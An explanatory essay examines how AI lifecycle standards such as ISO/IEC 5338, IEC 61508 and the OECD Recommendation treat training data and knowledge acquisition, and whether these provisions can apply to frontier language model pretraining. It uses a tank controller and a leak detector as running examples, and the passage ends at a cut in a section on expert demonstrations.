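# Training Data and Knowledge Acquisition in AI Lifecycle Standards, and Whether They Can Be Applied to Frontier Pretraining

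## Stages, processes and phases in development standards

A lifecycle standard lists the work an organisation should do on a technical system, from first idea to retirement. Older standards cover machinery, electronics and software, whose behaviour engineers and programmers specify. Newer standards for artificial intelligence (AI) add work on the data a system learns from and the human knowledge that goes into it. Developers train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, on text from much of the public web. Nobody has settled whether the added work is feasible at that scale, or how much it would reveal about the finished model.

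Suppose a firm builds a controller that shuts a valve when the pressure in a tank rises too high. The buyer cannot tell by looking at the controller whether it will work when needed, perhaps once in ten years, but can ask which hazards the firm considered, who reviewed the design, which tests the firm ran and whether anyone changed the design afterwards. A lifecycle standard sets such questions in advance, so that the supplier and assessor work from the same list. For example, the checklist for software assessors in the CASS Scheme Association's *CASS-508-SW* (2023) has eighteen numbered targets for software design and development and seven for verification, with one column for supporting documents and another for the assessor's comments.

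In these standards, a stage is a period in a system's life, such as design or operation. A process is a set of activities with a purpose and outcomes, and it may run in several stages, as testing does. The firm with the tank controller tests individual pieces of code during design, tests the whole controller once it is installed in the plant, and tests again after every modification.

### The safety lifecycle of IEC 61508

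The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) writes standards for electrical and electronic technology. Its *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), known as IEC 61508, is the second edition of a standard first published in 1998. Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. The standard is deliberately general, and committees for particular industries write their own versions within its framework. The SP Technical Research Institute of Sweden's *Functional Safety* presents it alongside IEC 61511 for the process industry, IEC 62061 for machinery and ISO 26262 for road vehicles.

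IEC organises the work as a "safety lifecycle". By the definition reproduced in USPAS's *Controlling Risks Safety Lifecycle* (2012), course slides from the US Particle Accelerator School, this covers the necessary activities from the concept phase of a project until none of its safety systems is available for use any longer. IEC says "phase" where ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, says "stage". The overall safety lifecycle has sixteen phases ("E/E/PE" abbreviates "electrical/electronic/programmable electronic"):

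1. Concept
2. Definition of the scope
3. Analysis of hazards and risks
4. Safety requirements for the whole installation
5. Allocation of those requirements to particular systems and measures
6. Planning of operation and maintenance
7. Planning of safety validation
8. Planning of installation and commissioning
9. Specification of what the E/E/PE safety systems must do
10. Realisation (design and building) of the E/E/PE safety systems
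11. Specification and realisation of other measures that reduce risk
12. Installation and commissioning
13. Safety validation of the whole
14. Operation, with maintenance and repair
15. Modification and retrofit
16. Decommissioning or disposal

The numbered phases do not follow a strict order in time. The three planning phases, 6 to 8, run in parallel, and a modification in phase 15 sends the project back to whichever earlier phase it affects. Several entries, including hazard analysis, describe an activity more than a period. Verification has its own clause in Part 1 of the standard but no number in the list, because engineers verify the output of every phase.

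Software has its own lifecycle within phase 10, set out in Part 3 of the same standard (IEC, 2010). It begins with specifying the software's safety requirements and planning validation. Design and development follow, from architecture through detailed design and coding to testing the modules and the integrated software. Engineers then integrate the software with its hardware, write procedures for operation and modification, and validate the software's part in system safety. Modification and verification have their own clauses. None of these headings mentions collecting or preparing data, though that alone does not prove that the standard ignores data.

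A third edition is due in early 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page, and IEC (2026) lists 13 November 2026 as the close of voting on Part 1. The phase headings seem likely to stay the same, since IEC's draft of Part 1 (2025) has the same clause for each phase as the 2010 text, and IEC's draft of Part 3 (2025) keeps the software headings. The draft of Part 1 adds a statement of scope on AI, which sorts algorithms into three "software technology classes". The standard would apply on its own to class I, but to class II only together with the additional requirements of a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The draft's scope makes no such provision for class III.

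### Safety integrity levels

A safety function is something a protective system does to reach or keep a safe state despite a particular hazard, such as closing a valve before a tank bursts. Johnson's *IEC 61508 (Definitions)* quotes the standard's definition of safety integrity as the probability that the system performs its safety functions satisfactorily, under all the stated conditions, within a stated period. A safety integrity level (SIL) is one of four grades that specify how much safety integrity a function needs, from SIL 1, the least demanding, to SIL 4, the most.

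IEC links the levels to target failure measures and limits how low the target for a single system may be. For a function that is rarely needed, the limit is an average probability of dangerous failure of 10⁻⁵ per demand. For a function in frequent or continuous use, it is 10⁻⁹ per hour, or about one dangerous failure in 114,000 years of operation. The level a given function needs follows from the risk analysis and is not set by the standard.

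No firm can test software for 114,000 years, and software does not wear out as a valve does. Software faults are systematic, meaning that every copy contains the fault and fails when the triggering conditions arise. IEC accepts that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified", but it lets a firm treat a safety function's target as achieved if the firm has met all the requirements of the standard. A software SIL therefore rests largely on records of work done, because there is no measured failure rate. This is reasonable where careful specification, coding and review govern what a program will do. An equivalent claim for AI would require careful work on data to govern what a trained model will do in the same way, and it is much less clear that it does.

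### ISO/IEC 5338 and the standards beneath it

Two general standards catalogue development processes without a particular focus on safety. ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207 covers software, and ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288 covers whole systems, which may include software. (IEEE is the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers.) IEC 61513 (IEC, 2026), a standard for instrumentation and control in nuclear power plants, describes 15288 as the overarching concept and itself as a deeper treatment of safety within that field. It allows a plant to follow a lifecycle other than the illustrated ones, provided it satisfies the requirements.

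ISO's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system life cycle processes* (2023), or ISO/IEC 5338, extends the two catalogues to AI. The Bureau of Indian Standards (2024) adopted its text unchanged. ISO/IEC 5338 sorts its processes into three classes.

Generic processes are identical to those in 12207 and 15288. An organisation building an AI system follows the older text unchanged for infrastructure management, for example.

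Modified processes keep the purpose of the older process but add, remove or change elements, and each comes with AI-specific guidance. For example, the acquisition process in the older standards covers products and services. ISO/IEC 5338 extends it to data, which brings problems of cost, continuity and legal rights, and warns that the contracting and acceptance of datasets is "very difficult to formalize".

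Three of the technical processes are AI-specific, with no direct basis in either older standard: knowledge acquisition, AI data engineering and continuous validation. Knowledge acquisition means locating, collecting and refining what people know, in a form that a system can use. AI data engineering is, roughly, acquiring and preparing data for building and testing a model. Continuous validation means testing a model after deployment, because the data it receives in use may drift away from its training data.

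The standard gives an example lifecycle, with stages from inception to retirement, but does not prescribe one. An organisation may repeat stages or run them at the same time, as software teams do when they develop and operate a product in parallel. The example can mislead newcomers because it has a stage called "verification and validation", while verification and validation are also two separate processes. To conform, an organisation must carry out all the processes, activities and tasks, or justify and document leaving out any that are irrelevant to its system.

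This complicates any comparison with IEC 61508. ISO/IEC 5338 adds processes, whereas the list of sixteen consists of phases. Work that has no phase of its own may still take place within another phase.

### Verification, validation and configuration management

Verification is objective evidence that something meets its specified requirements. Under IEC 61511, as reproduced in the USPAS slides, engineers show "by review, analysis and/or testing" that the outputs of a phase satisfy the requirements for that phase. Validation is objective evidence that a system in use achieves its intended purpose. In the same slides, this means checking whether the system solves the problems that the hazard analysis identified.

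The tank controller shows how a system can pass verification but fail validation. Suppose the specification requires the valve to close within two seconds once the pressure reaches 8 bar. Engineers raise the pressure to 8 bar, the valve closes in one second, and the controller passes verification. But if the tank bursts at 7 bar, the controller fails validation because the requirement was wrong. Verification always needs a written requirement to check against. Someone has usually written one for a controller, but it is far from obvious what a requirement for a body of web text would contain.

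Machine learning also uses the word "validation" in an unrelated sense. Practitioners commonly divide their data into three parts: training data to fit the model, validation data to choose among candidate models or decide when to stop training, and test data for a final measurement. A good score on validation data therefore does not amount to validation in the standards' sense. The score is also a biased estimate of performance, because the developer used it to select the model.

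Configuration management means identifying the parts of a product, fixing their versions, controlling changes and checking the records. A configuration item is anything managed this way as a unit. IEC requires unique identification of every item needed to meet the safety integrity requirements, and its examples include safety analyses, specification and design documents, source code modules and test plans. A baseline is a fixed version of an item that someone with the authority to do so has approved, and any later change must be approved through a controlled procedure. A numbered copy of a file is therefore not a baseline until it has been approved.

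A baseline identifies the version that evidence applies to. If the firm tested version 12 of the controller's software and shipped version 13, the test report describes a different product. Similarly, a check on last month's copy of a dataset is weak evidence about a model trained on this month's copy unless someone knows what changed in between.

### How a language model gets its behaviour

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which start out more or less random. Its developer trains it in two main steps.

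In the first, pretraining, the developer runs the model over a pretraining corpus, a very large body of text and other data. A program cuts the text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. The training program looks up which token really does come next in the corpus and calculates a penalty, the loss, from the probability that the model gave to it. For a text of *T* tokens the average loss is

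L(θ) = −(1/T) Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where θ stands for the weights and xₜ for the token at position *t*. With natural logarithms, a model that gave the right token a probability of 0.5 incurs a loss of 0.69 at that position, and one that gave it 0.01 incurs 4.61. The program then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and moves on to the next batch of text. For a large model this continues over trillions of tokens.

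Pretraining produces a model that can continue almost any text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training, the second step, adjusts the same weights using more selective data. This data may consist of sample conversations with good answers, judgements by people or other models about which of two answers is better, and mathematics or programming tasks whose results a computer can check. A finished model has therefore been trained on at least two bodies of data, which differ in size and purpose, and an organisation that wanted to control its training data would have to control both.

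Programmers write the training program and choose the model's architecture and much of its data, but they do not write the rules by which the model answers a chemistry question or declines a request. ISO/IEC 5338, as reprinted by the Bureau of Indian Standards, states that the behaviour of such models "is not programmed but is instead learned from the data". The standard also describes this behaviour as emergent, an indirect result of the training data, and notes that formal testing of a model's correctness has inherent limits.

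A reviewer can open the tank controller's source code and find the line that closes the valve at 8 bar. A language model's source code, however, contains nothing about the model's opinions or mistakes. Those depend on the weights, which no one can read line by line, and the weights depend heavily on the training data. People can read the documents in that data, which is a large part of the case for giving data its own process.

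## The data engineering process in AI lifecycle standards

Clause 6.4.8 of ISO/IEC 5338 sets out the AI data engineering process, which is meant to ensure that an organisation can use its data to create and verify AI models. How much the process matters depends on the kind of model. Data is the main input of a machine learning model. For a heuristic model, people write the computation themselves as procedures, rules or probabilities, and use data mainly to work out the rules and test the result.

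In the text that the Bureau of Indian Standards reprints, the process has nine outcomes, which describe the situation once the work has succeeded. In plainer words:

1. The organisation has identified, sampled and obtained the data it needs.
2. Training data, and validation data where necessary, are ready for the model in a suitable format.
3. Test data are ready.
4. Engineers have data that they can analyse by hand to understand the problem better.
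5. They have identified any automated processes that extract, transform and load the data.
6. The recording and use of personal information comply with the law.
7. Metadata and similar records exist for tracing, documenting and maintaining the data, and for configuration management.
8. The organisation retires data in good time.
9. It manages multi-modal data, such as a mixture of voice, images and sensor readings.

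Only the sixth outcome has an external standard, the law. The others mostly state that something exists or has been done, and none specifies how good the data must be. Quality appears only among the seven activities, which are acquiring or selecting data, labelling it, exploring it, analysing its quality, documenting its history, preparing it and protecting it.

### Acquiring and labelling data

Suppose the firm that makes tank controllers wants a model to recognise a leaking valve by its sound. The input is a recording and the output is "leak" or "no leak", so the firm needs many recordings for which it knows the right answer. ISO/IEC 5338's examples of ways to gather such data are taking it from an existing store, recording a process as it runs, and staging events to record them. The firm might use recordings from old maintenance visits, leave microphones for a month beside valves in use,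 or record a technician loosening a valve.

The standard's main example of what can go wrong is a model that learned to recognise wolves from labelled photographs. All the wolf photographs were taken in winter, so the model could identify wolves by detecting snow. Testing it on photographs set aside from the same collection would not reveal the problem, because those wolves also stand in snow. The problem shows up only with photographs from elsewhere, such as one of a wolf on summer grass. The standard concludes that the test data should have come from a different source. Its verification clause is more permissive, allowing test data from a separate part of the same source while noting that a different source is a better test of whether the model generalises.

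This advice is hard to follow with a pretraining corpus drawn from much of the public web, because text from a website outside the corpus may closely resemble or duplicate text inside it.

An organisation may also have to keep acquiring data after it finishes the first model. The standard gives the example of a model that predicts the selling price of land. As the economy changes, so does the relation between a plot's features and its price, so the organisation needs new data to test the model and perhaps retrain it. It should also retire the data that reflects the old relation.

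Labelling means assigning each case the output the model should produce. People usually do this by hand, and their judgements differ. For example, one technician may hear a leak where another hears wind. A strictly controlled process can help prevent the resulting bias and noise. Labellers should be competent in the subject and trained in the labelling tool. Depending on the risk of the application, someone else can review and correct the labels.

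The recommendations also cover labelling software, which could add errors of its own, for instance by compressing the recordings until a faint hiss disappears, or by suggesting a label that tired people accept. An organisation should therefore evaluate the tool's features and validate the tool. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), the fourth part of the ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality, has further guidance on labelling training data.

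Pretraining has no labellers in this sense, because the next token is already in the text. It was supplied by the people who wrote the web pages, whom the developer neither chose nor trained. A developer could presumably leave labelling out for the pretraining corpus and document the reason, as the standard's conformance rule allows. In post-training, however, people who judge which of two answers is better are labelling data, and the advice on competence and review fits them well. When another model judges the answers, the tool itself produces the labels, so validating it matters much more than validating software that only displays recordings and stores people's answers.

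### Exploring, checking and preparing data

Exploration helps engineers understand the subject, the problem and the faults in the data. If the firm sorts its recordings by site, it may find that one plant contributed almost nothing, or that the microphones at another recorded at a much higher volume. It can then collect more data or adjust what it has.

Quality analysis guides the selection, cleaning and correction of data. Under ISO/IEC 5338, data should be sufficient in quantity, varied enough to represent the conditions in which the model will be used, and biased only within acceptable limits. Training data should preferably have the same balance of cases as will occur in use, but developers should also pay attention to edge cases. These two aims conflict when the dangerous case is rare. If one recording in 10,000 contains a leak, then 100,000 recordings with the natural balance contain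 about ten leaks, which is probably too few to learn from. Developers could address this by following the standard's clause on risk management, which suggests taking extra care to include risky situations, with the correct decisions, in the training data.

The developer of a general-purpose language model cannot list in advance what users will ask, so there is no defined set of expected data for the training corpus to represent.

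An organisation can look for bias by checking whether the desired behaviour is well balanced across attributes such as gender or ethnicity. Deleting the attribute is often not enough, because other fields can stand in for it, as a postcode may for ethnicity. Quality analysis also covers data poisoning, in which someone changes, removes or adds data to make the model behave badly. New problems can appear over time, so the drafters advise organisations to automate their checks. A script that rejects recordings shorter than two seconds, for example, also documents that minimum length.

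Data preparation covers extracting, merging, cleaning, filtering, correcting, augmenting and converting data, and handling missing values. According to the standard, its goal is to produce features, the properties of the data that the model receives as input. For the leak detector, a feature might be the loudness of a recording in a certain frequency band. The standard notes that a model with fewer features is generally easier to train and less exposed to errors in the data. This approach suits small models with narrow tasks but fits language models poorly, because their input is the token sequence itself, which developers do not reduce to a few informative properties.

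ISO/IEC 5338 gives five grounds for filtering data out:

- it is not useful for creating or verifying the model;
- there is more of it than necessary, so a sample will do;
- it introduces unwanted bias or discrimination;
- privacy law requires the organisation to remove or de-identify it;
- it is sensitive and needs protection from unauthorised access.

None of these plainly covers a developer who removes text because it would teach a model something dangerous, such as how to make a weapon. The clause mentions generative AI only as a means of producing metadata.

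The standard describes data preparation as exploratory and often ad hoc. An engineer may write a few lines of code, look at the result, fix some entries by hand and run another script, after which nobody can repeat the sequence exactly. It is therefore better to automate the preparation, test it and make it reusable by others. This advice fits large corpora well, since nobody can prepare billions of documents by hand.

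The last activity on the list, protection, is necessary because data engineering gives attackers more targets. An intruder can attack the stored training data without touching the finished system. Gathering data about individuals from several sources also increases the risk to privacy, so the organisation may need techniques that conceal their identities.

### Lineage and provenance

ISO/IEC 5338 distinguishes data lineage from data provenance. Data lineage is the record of where data came from, how it was changed and where it moved. Data provenance also covers a dataset's origins, along with the people, systems and processes that produced it.

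For example, the lineage of a recording of a leak might show that it came from the northern plant on 3 March, went to the firm's server, was cut into six ten-second clips, was combined with recordings from two other plants in a single dataset and was used to train version 4 of the model. Its provenance would identify the microphone and its settings, the technician who labelled the clips, the version of the script that cut them and the company that owned the recording.

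The standard describes how engineers can use lineage to trace an error back to its root cause, or to trace a fault in the source data forward into the product versions that contain it. If the firm learns that a microphone was defective, it can use lineage to find the datasets and model versions that include recordings from that microphone. Tracing backwards is less conclusive for a trained model. If version 4 mistakes rain for leaks, lineage identifies all the recordings that went into version 4, but not which of them caused the mistake.

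Neither record is complete for text from the web. A developer that copies a page can store its address and the date, which is enough to begin a lineage, but often cannot find out who wrote the text, whether a program generated it, or where the page's owner copied it from.

### A process, a phase or part of a stage

ISO/IEC 5338 treats data engineering as a process that can run in several lifecycle stages. Work on data begins before model training, since an organisation that wants to reuse personal data must first consider whether the law permits the new purpose. It continues in maintenance, when engineers may collect new training data and change how they prepare it, and ends in disposal, which the standard applies to data as well as systems.

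An annex shows that the drafters could have put work on data under information management, one of the older software processes in ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, instead of giving it a separate process with its own outcomes and activities. In the annex, they fitted several published AI projects to those older processes. One project predicted patients' eyesight after laser surgery, and the drafters classified its removal of outliers and treatment of missing values as information management. They did the same with the labelling of sentences for a model that recognises what users want, although that project had done the labelling in its training stage.

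The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body with 38 member countries, makes data work a phase. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which the organisation last revised in May 2024, gives an AI system lifecycle of seven phases:

1. Plan and design
2. Collect and process data
3. Build models, or adapt existing models to specific tasks
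4. Test, evaluate, verify and validate
5. Make available for use, or deploy
6. Operate and monitor
7. Retire or decommission

The 2019 version had two levels, with steps grouped into phases. Securiti's *Risk Management and the Lifecycle of AI*, a course page from a data security company, summarises it as four phases: "design, data and models", verification and validation, deployment, and operation and monitoring. The first phase contained planning and design, data collection and processing, and model building and interpretation. Data collection was therefore a step within a larger phase, and it became a separate phase in 2024.

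In a report to ministers before the revision, the OECD (2024) explained that its later work already used a one-level list, as did the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The OECD judged the shorter form "substantively the same but clearer". So making data a phase does not reflect a new view of how much data matters. The revision also added a mention of adapting an existing model, which suits developers who start from someone else's language model, and made retirement a phase.

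ISO/IEC 22989, the terminology standard for AI (*Information technology*, 2022), has no lifecycle stage for data. It lists eight stages: inception, design and development, verification and validation, deployment, operation and monitoring, continuous validation, re-evaluation, and retirement. Training, validation and test data appear in a separate chapter on AI concepts. Data work most likely belongs to design and development, because ISO/IEC 5338, which bases its example stages on this standard, gives AI data engineering and model training as examples of what needs special source code controls in "the design and development stages".

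An annex to ISO/IEC 22989 maps the standard's lifecycle to the OECD's. The annex dates from July 2022, when the OECD lifecycle still had two levels and a single phase covered design, data and models. The OECD has since revised its lifecycle, so the standard's design and development stage would now have to correspond to at least two OECD phases, one for data and one for building models.

A draft amendment to ISO/IEC 22989 on generative AI seems unlikely to alter the stages. DIN's *Information technology* (2025), the German standards institute's entry for the draft, describes the amendment as adding terms relating to generative AI. Voting on the draft ran from 25 August to 17 November 2025, according to SIST's *Information technology* (2025), the Slovenian edition. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025) gives 17 March 2027 as the publication date of the European version.

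Even a change to the stages would not automatically apply to ISO/IEC 5338, because it cites the 2022 edition by date. But it cites ISO/IEC 23053, a framework for machine learning systems, without a date, so amendments to that standard do apply. *Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Using Machine Learning (ML)* (2025), from the British standards body BSI, is a draft amendment to ISO/IEC 23053 on generative AI.

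ISO/IEC 8183, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Data life cycle framework* (2023), divides the data life cycle into ten stages: idea conception, business requirements, data planning, data acquisition, data preparation, building a model, system deployment, system operation, data decommissioning and system decommissioning. The data passes through the seven stages from data planning to data decommissioning, and the other three concern the system as a whole. An organisation can assign suitable processes to each stage, so the framework is compatible with ISO/IEC 5338.

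This framework helps an organisation control a dataset partly because the organisation specifies its data requirements in the second stage, before it processes any data. In the planning stage, it considers how much data it needs, from which sources and in what format, whether to add synthetic data, and what licences, security and safety require. These two stages set a definite time for writing the requirements that verification depends on.

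The other is that data has its own decommissioning, separate from the system's, in which the organisation may securely delete, archive or repurpose the data. A developer whose licence for a collection of news articles expires might delete the articles while the model remains in service. Deleting them does not change the weights, so the model keeps whatever it learned. Deletion can also conflict with configuration management, for which ISO/IEC 5338 recommends keeping older data in some cases so that the organisation can return to an earlier version of the system.

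| Document | Where data work appears | What it provides for the end of the data |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 5338 | A process that can run in one or more stages | Timely retirement is an outcome, and the disposal process covers data |
| OECD, 2019 wording | A step within the "design, data and models" phase | No separate entry |
| OECD, 2024 wording | A phase, "collect and process data" | No separate entry |
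| ISO/IEC 22989 | No stage of its own, probably part of design and development | No separate entry |
| ISO/IEC 8183 | Separate stages for planning, acquisition and preparation | A stage for decommissioning data |

Treating data engineering as a process or a phase can affect whether anyone has to check the dataset before the project moves on. Under IEC 61508, engineers verify the output of every phase, so they would have to check the dataset at the end of a data phase. A process that runs throughout the lifecycle does not by itself require this check, although ISO/IEC 5338 notes that stages can have entry and exit criteria. The OECD has a phase for data, but its phases often repeat and need not follow in order, and its text attaches no check to the end of any of them.

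### Requirements and recommendations

In ISO standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility. An organisation that claims to conform must meet the requirements but may decide not to follow a recommendation. In clause 6.4.8, a single "shall" requires the project to carry out all seven activities in accordance with the organisation's own policies and procedures. Almost everything below that sentence is weaker. Labellers "should" be competent, reviewers "can" correct their labels, a different source of test data is "helpful" and automated checks are "advisable".

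An assessor could therefore object if the firm with the leak detector had done no quality analysis, but would find it much harder to object that the analysis was poor. This is because the clause sets no figures for sufficient quantity or acceptable bias, and the organisation sets the policies that govern the work. Such flexibility is understandable in a standard that covers data as different as land prices and medical images, but it allows two organisations to conform while controlling their data to very different degrees.

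The requirements are firmer for safety-related systems. Under clause 6.3.4.3, on risk management, an organisation whose AI system is related to safety "shall have an audit trail". The trail must include elements such as data provenance, validation of data sources, risk analysis and mitigation, and decisions. For other AI systems, the standard says only that an audit trail can be recommended. But the clause's next sentence requires the development of "an AI system" to include an audit strategy, without limiting this to safety-related systems, though the drafters may have meant only those.

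This is ISO/IEC 5338's clearest obligation concerning a dataset's history. Its list includes provenance but not lineage, even though an investigator who finds faulty data would need lineage to discover which models were trained on it. One of the standard's examples, a record of how the model was created, would partly fill this gap.

It is also uncertain when the obligation applies to a frontier developer. The introduction to ISO/IEC 5338 gives health care and traffic control as areas related to safety. A developer that pretrains a general-purpose model may not know whether a customer will later use it in a hospital. If one does, it may be too late to reconstruct where the training text came from, so the developer would have to keep the records from the start.

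Under the OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), people and organisations with an active role in the AI lifecycle should ensure traceability for datasets, processes and decisions, so that others can analyse a system's outputs. This covers every AI system, not only those related to safety, but it has less force than the text discussed above because it is a recommendation and applies only as far as is appropriate to the context and consistent with the state of the art.

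### Accepting a dataset from a supplier

Many organisations obtain data from someone else. Under clause 6.1.1.3 of ISO/IEC 5338, buying data should follow the acquisition process, which includes acceptance, where the buyer checks the delivery against the contract and agrees to take it. ISO/IEC 5338 describes acceptance as "very difficult to formalize" for datasets but does not explain why.

A buyer of the tank controller can write an acceptance test into the contract, such as requiring the valve to close within two seconds at 8 bar. If the buyer wants 10,000 labelled recordings of valves, the contract can specify the number, the file format and the allowed share of wrong labels. The buyer's technicians might check the labels by listening to 200 recordings chosen at random, and disagree with six labels, or 3 per cent. But the buyer wants recordings from which a model can learn to detect leaks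 at the buyer's own plant, and nobody can measure that by inspecting the recordings. It becomes clear only after training, and a bad result may then be due to the data, the model or the training method.

Under the standard, acceptance is also provisional. After a buyer accepts a dataset, further development or retraining may follow while the system is in operation, to keep the dataset in line with changing requirements. A contract can allow for this, but it must then cover deliveries whose content nobody can specify when the parties sign.

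Text that a developer gathers from the public web usually comes without a supplier or a contract of this kind, so nobody has promised that it is accurate, lawful to use or free of tampering. The developer has to set any acceptance criteria itself, and no outside party has to agree that the text meets them.

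## Knowledge acquisition as a lifecycle process

Clause 6.4.7 of ISO/IEC 5338 treats knowledge acquisition as a separate process and places it just before data engineering. For example, the firm with the leak detector has to learn what a leak sounds like, when leaks are hard to hear and which harmless noises resemble them before it records any valves. Maintenance technicians know this, though they may never have written it down.

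The standard takes its definition of knowledge acquisition from ISO/IEC 2382, an information technology vocabulary. The Bureau of Indian Standards reprint defines it as the "process of locating, collecting, and refining knowledge" and converting it into a form that a knowledge-based system can process further. A knowledge-based system works from an explicit store of facts and rules, which a language model does not have. But a note to the definition adds that knowledge acquisition is an important component of machine learning.

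ISO/IEC 5338 relies on the AI terminology standard, ISO/IEC 22989, for its definition of knowledge: "abstracted information about objects, events, concepts or rules", together with their relationships and properties, organised for systematic use towards a goal. Data become information once they have enough context for someone to interpret them. For example, a sound meter's reading of 62 is data. "62 decibels, one metre from valve 14, with the valve closed" is information. "A closed valve louder than 55 decibels is probably leaking" is knowledge, because it generalises and someone can act on it. ISO/IEC 22989 adds that the term does not imply that a machine understands anything.

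### Three outcomes and five activities

Clause 6.4.7 has three outcomes, none of which requires the acquired knowledge to be correct: the organisation has identified the knowledge it needs to create the model, has stored what it gathered, and can trace how it acquired that knowledge.

The clause requires five activities, which each organisation carries out under its own policies:

1. Define the scope and criteria, such as the domain, the aspect of it that matters and how recent the knowledge must be.
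2. Find sources, which may be publications, data or experts.
3. Extract the knowledge by studying the publications, analysing the data, and interviewing or observing the experts.
4. Gather knowledge about the domain and the problem, by similar means or by involving stakeholders who already have it.
5. Manage the result.

The third and fourth activities overlap so much that an assessor would struggle to find one without the other. The only detail on the fifth is a note about sharing knowledge between projects. The clause also gives no method for settling disagreements between experts or checking that an expert is right.

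Suppose the leak detector firm discards all sound below 1 kilohertz because a technician said in an interview that leaks never sound that low. Traceability would require that, if an investigator later asks why, the firm can produce the interview notes, with the technician's name and the date.

### Two routes into a model

In a rule-based system, developers write the knowledge into the model. They might program the leak detector to report a leak whenever a closed valve is louder than 55 decibels. ISO/IEC 5338 calls this step knowledge programming and assigns it to its implementation process. A reviewer can read the finished rule and ask who supplied it, so the standard recommends code review for knowledge in this form.

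In machine learning, people use the knowledge to select data, prepare it and engineer the model. If the technicians say that leaks are hardest to hear in rain, the firm records valves in rain. The advice affects which recordings exist but is not written anywhere in the model, so mistaken advice is harder to find. If leaks do sometimes sound below 1 kilohertz, the firm has removed the evidence from its training data, and there is no false rule for a reviewer to find. A record of the advice may be the only place where the mistake is visible, so traceability arguably matters more here than in a rule-based system.

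ISO/IEC 5338 is somewhat inconsistent about this second route. Its outline of key development steps includes knowledge acquisition for heuristic models but omits it for machine learning. Yet its clause on AI system concepts states that both kinds of model require data as well as knowledge, and clause 6.4.7 covers both kinds of system. A machine learning developer who skipped the process would have to justify the omission, which would be difficult given the text of clause 6.4.7.

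It is also unclear whether training counts as knowledge acquisition. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Reference architecture of knowledge engineering* (2024), or ISO/IEC 5392, uses the same definition but notes that machine learning can involve knowledge acquisition "both with and without human intervention". It also classes machine learning models as a type of knowledge, "knowledge of methods". On that reading, pretraining on web text is knowledge acquisition on an enormous scale, and the developer would have to trace whatever the model learned. ISO/IEC 5338 avoids this result by limiting its process to the knowledge needed to create the model, which excludes what the model then learns.

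### Expert systems and the bottleneck

The process comes from work on expert systems, programs that use knowledge supplied by human specialists to solve problems in a narrow field. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter by researchers who built such programs, describes an early lesson from DENDRAL, a chemistry program. Its first version stored the atomic weight of carbon inside a function, so the programmers had to change the function for each new element or isotope. They moved such facts into separate data structures, which were much easier to edit. Getting specialist knowledge into the program was still, in their word, a "bottleneck".

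Later writers often credit the bottleneck to Edward Feigenbaum, although the chapter cites a 1970 paper by Buchanan and colleagues for it. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Feigenbaum (1977) described acquiring experts' knowledge as one of the important problems in designing these systems, along with representing and using it. He called people who did this work knowledge engineers. According to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, he also coined "knowledge engineering", and the term came into general use in about 1975. ISO/IEC 5392 dates the beginning of the field to the late 1980s, which is at least a decade too late.

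A knowledge engineer questions the expert, works out the concepts and relations in the field, and puts them into a form the program can use. The engineer knows far less about the subject than the expert, who often knows nothing about programming, so misunderstandings are likely.

MYCIN, a program of the 1970s that advised on treating infections, shows how an expert's answer became a rule. In an example from the 1974 version, the user entered four conditions in English:

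- the organism is a gram-negative rod (a rod-shaped bacterium that reacts in a certain way to a laboratory dye);
- it is anaerobic, meaning that it grows without oxygen;
- it came from the patient's blood;
- it probably entered the body through the digestive tract.

The user entered the conclusion that the organism was probably a *Bacteroides*. MYCIN prompted for a certainty from 1 to 10, and the user typed 9. The program translated the rule into its internal code, numbered it RULE200 and printed it in English for approval. The rule now had five conditions, because the program had split "gram-negative rod" into stain and shape. The 9 had become "strongly suggestive evidence (.9)". The user approved the rule.

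The printed version mattered because programs could misinterpret the rules that experts typed. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) gives an example from TEIRESIAS, a program that helped experts correct MYCIN. An expert typed a rule with two conditions, and TEIRESIAS printed it back with four. One of the added conditions was that the patient had caught the infection in hospital. The expert saw the error and began to edit the rule.

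Rules still needed testing after they were approved. *Knowledge Engineering* describes a cycle in which the expert proposed a change and the engineer made it, then reran old cases to check whether it had caused problems. The expert then tried new cases until another problem appeared. Some experts could not decide how certain a rule's conclusion was until they had compared the rule with similar ones, although the team had expected them to write each rule without looking at the others. Some also needed to know how the program would use a rule before they could write it well.

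The chapter already suggested that learning from examples, such as hospital records, might automate much of this work. ISO/IEC 5392 combines the two approaches. It defines knowledge engineering as acquiring knowledge from experts and other sources and putting it into a knowledge base, and it gives three uses for that knowledge in machine learning. Developers can use it to clean and supplement input data, use it to supervise or explain the learning process, or include it in the training set, where the knowledge itself becomes data.

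### The OECD's "AI knowledge"

The OECD Recommendation gives a similar term, "AI knowledge", a different meaning. It defines the term as the skills and resources people need to understand and take part in the AI lifecycle, including managing risks. Examples include data, code, algorithms, models, know-how, training programmes and governance.

A course on training neural networks is AI knowledge in this sense. A technician's knowledge of how valves leak would be a much less natural example, although it is what the firm needs to acquire under clause 6.4.7. A developer could therefore have plenty of AI knowledge without having asked anyone about valves. The OECD's term also covers data, which ISO/IEC 5338 handles in a separate process.

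### Expert demonstrations and grading rubrics

Frontier developers rarely write rules for a model to follow step by step, but they still need to get expertise into it. An item can be data, knowledge, a requirement or all three, depending on how it is used. It is data if the developer trains or tests the model on it, knowledge if it guides the people who choose the data or design the training, and a requirement if someone can check the result against it.

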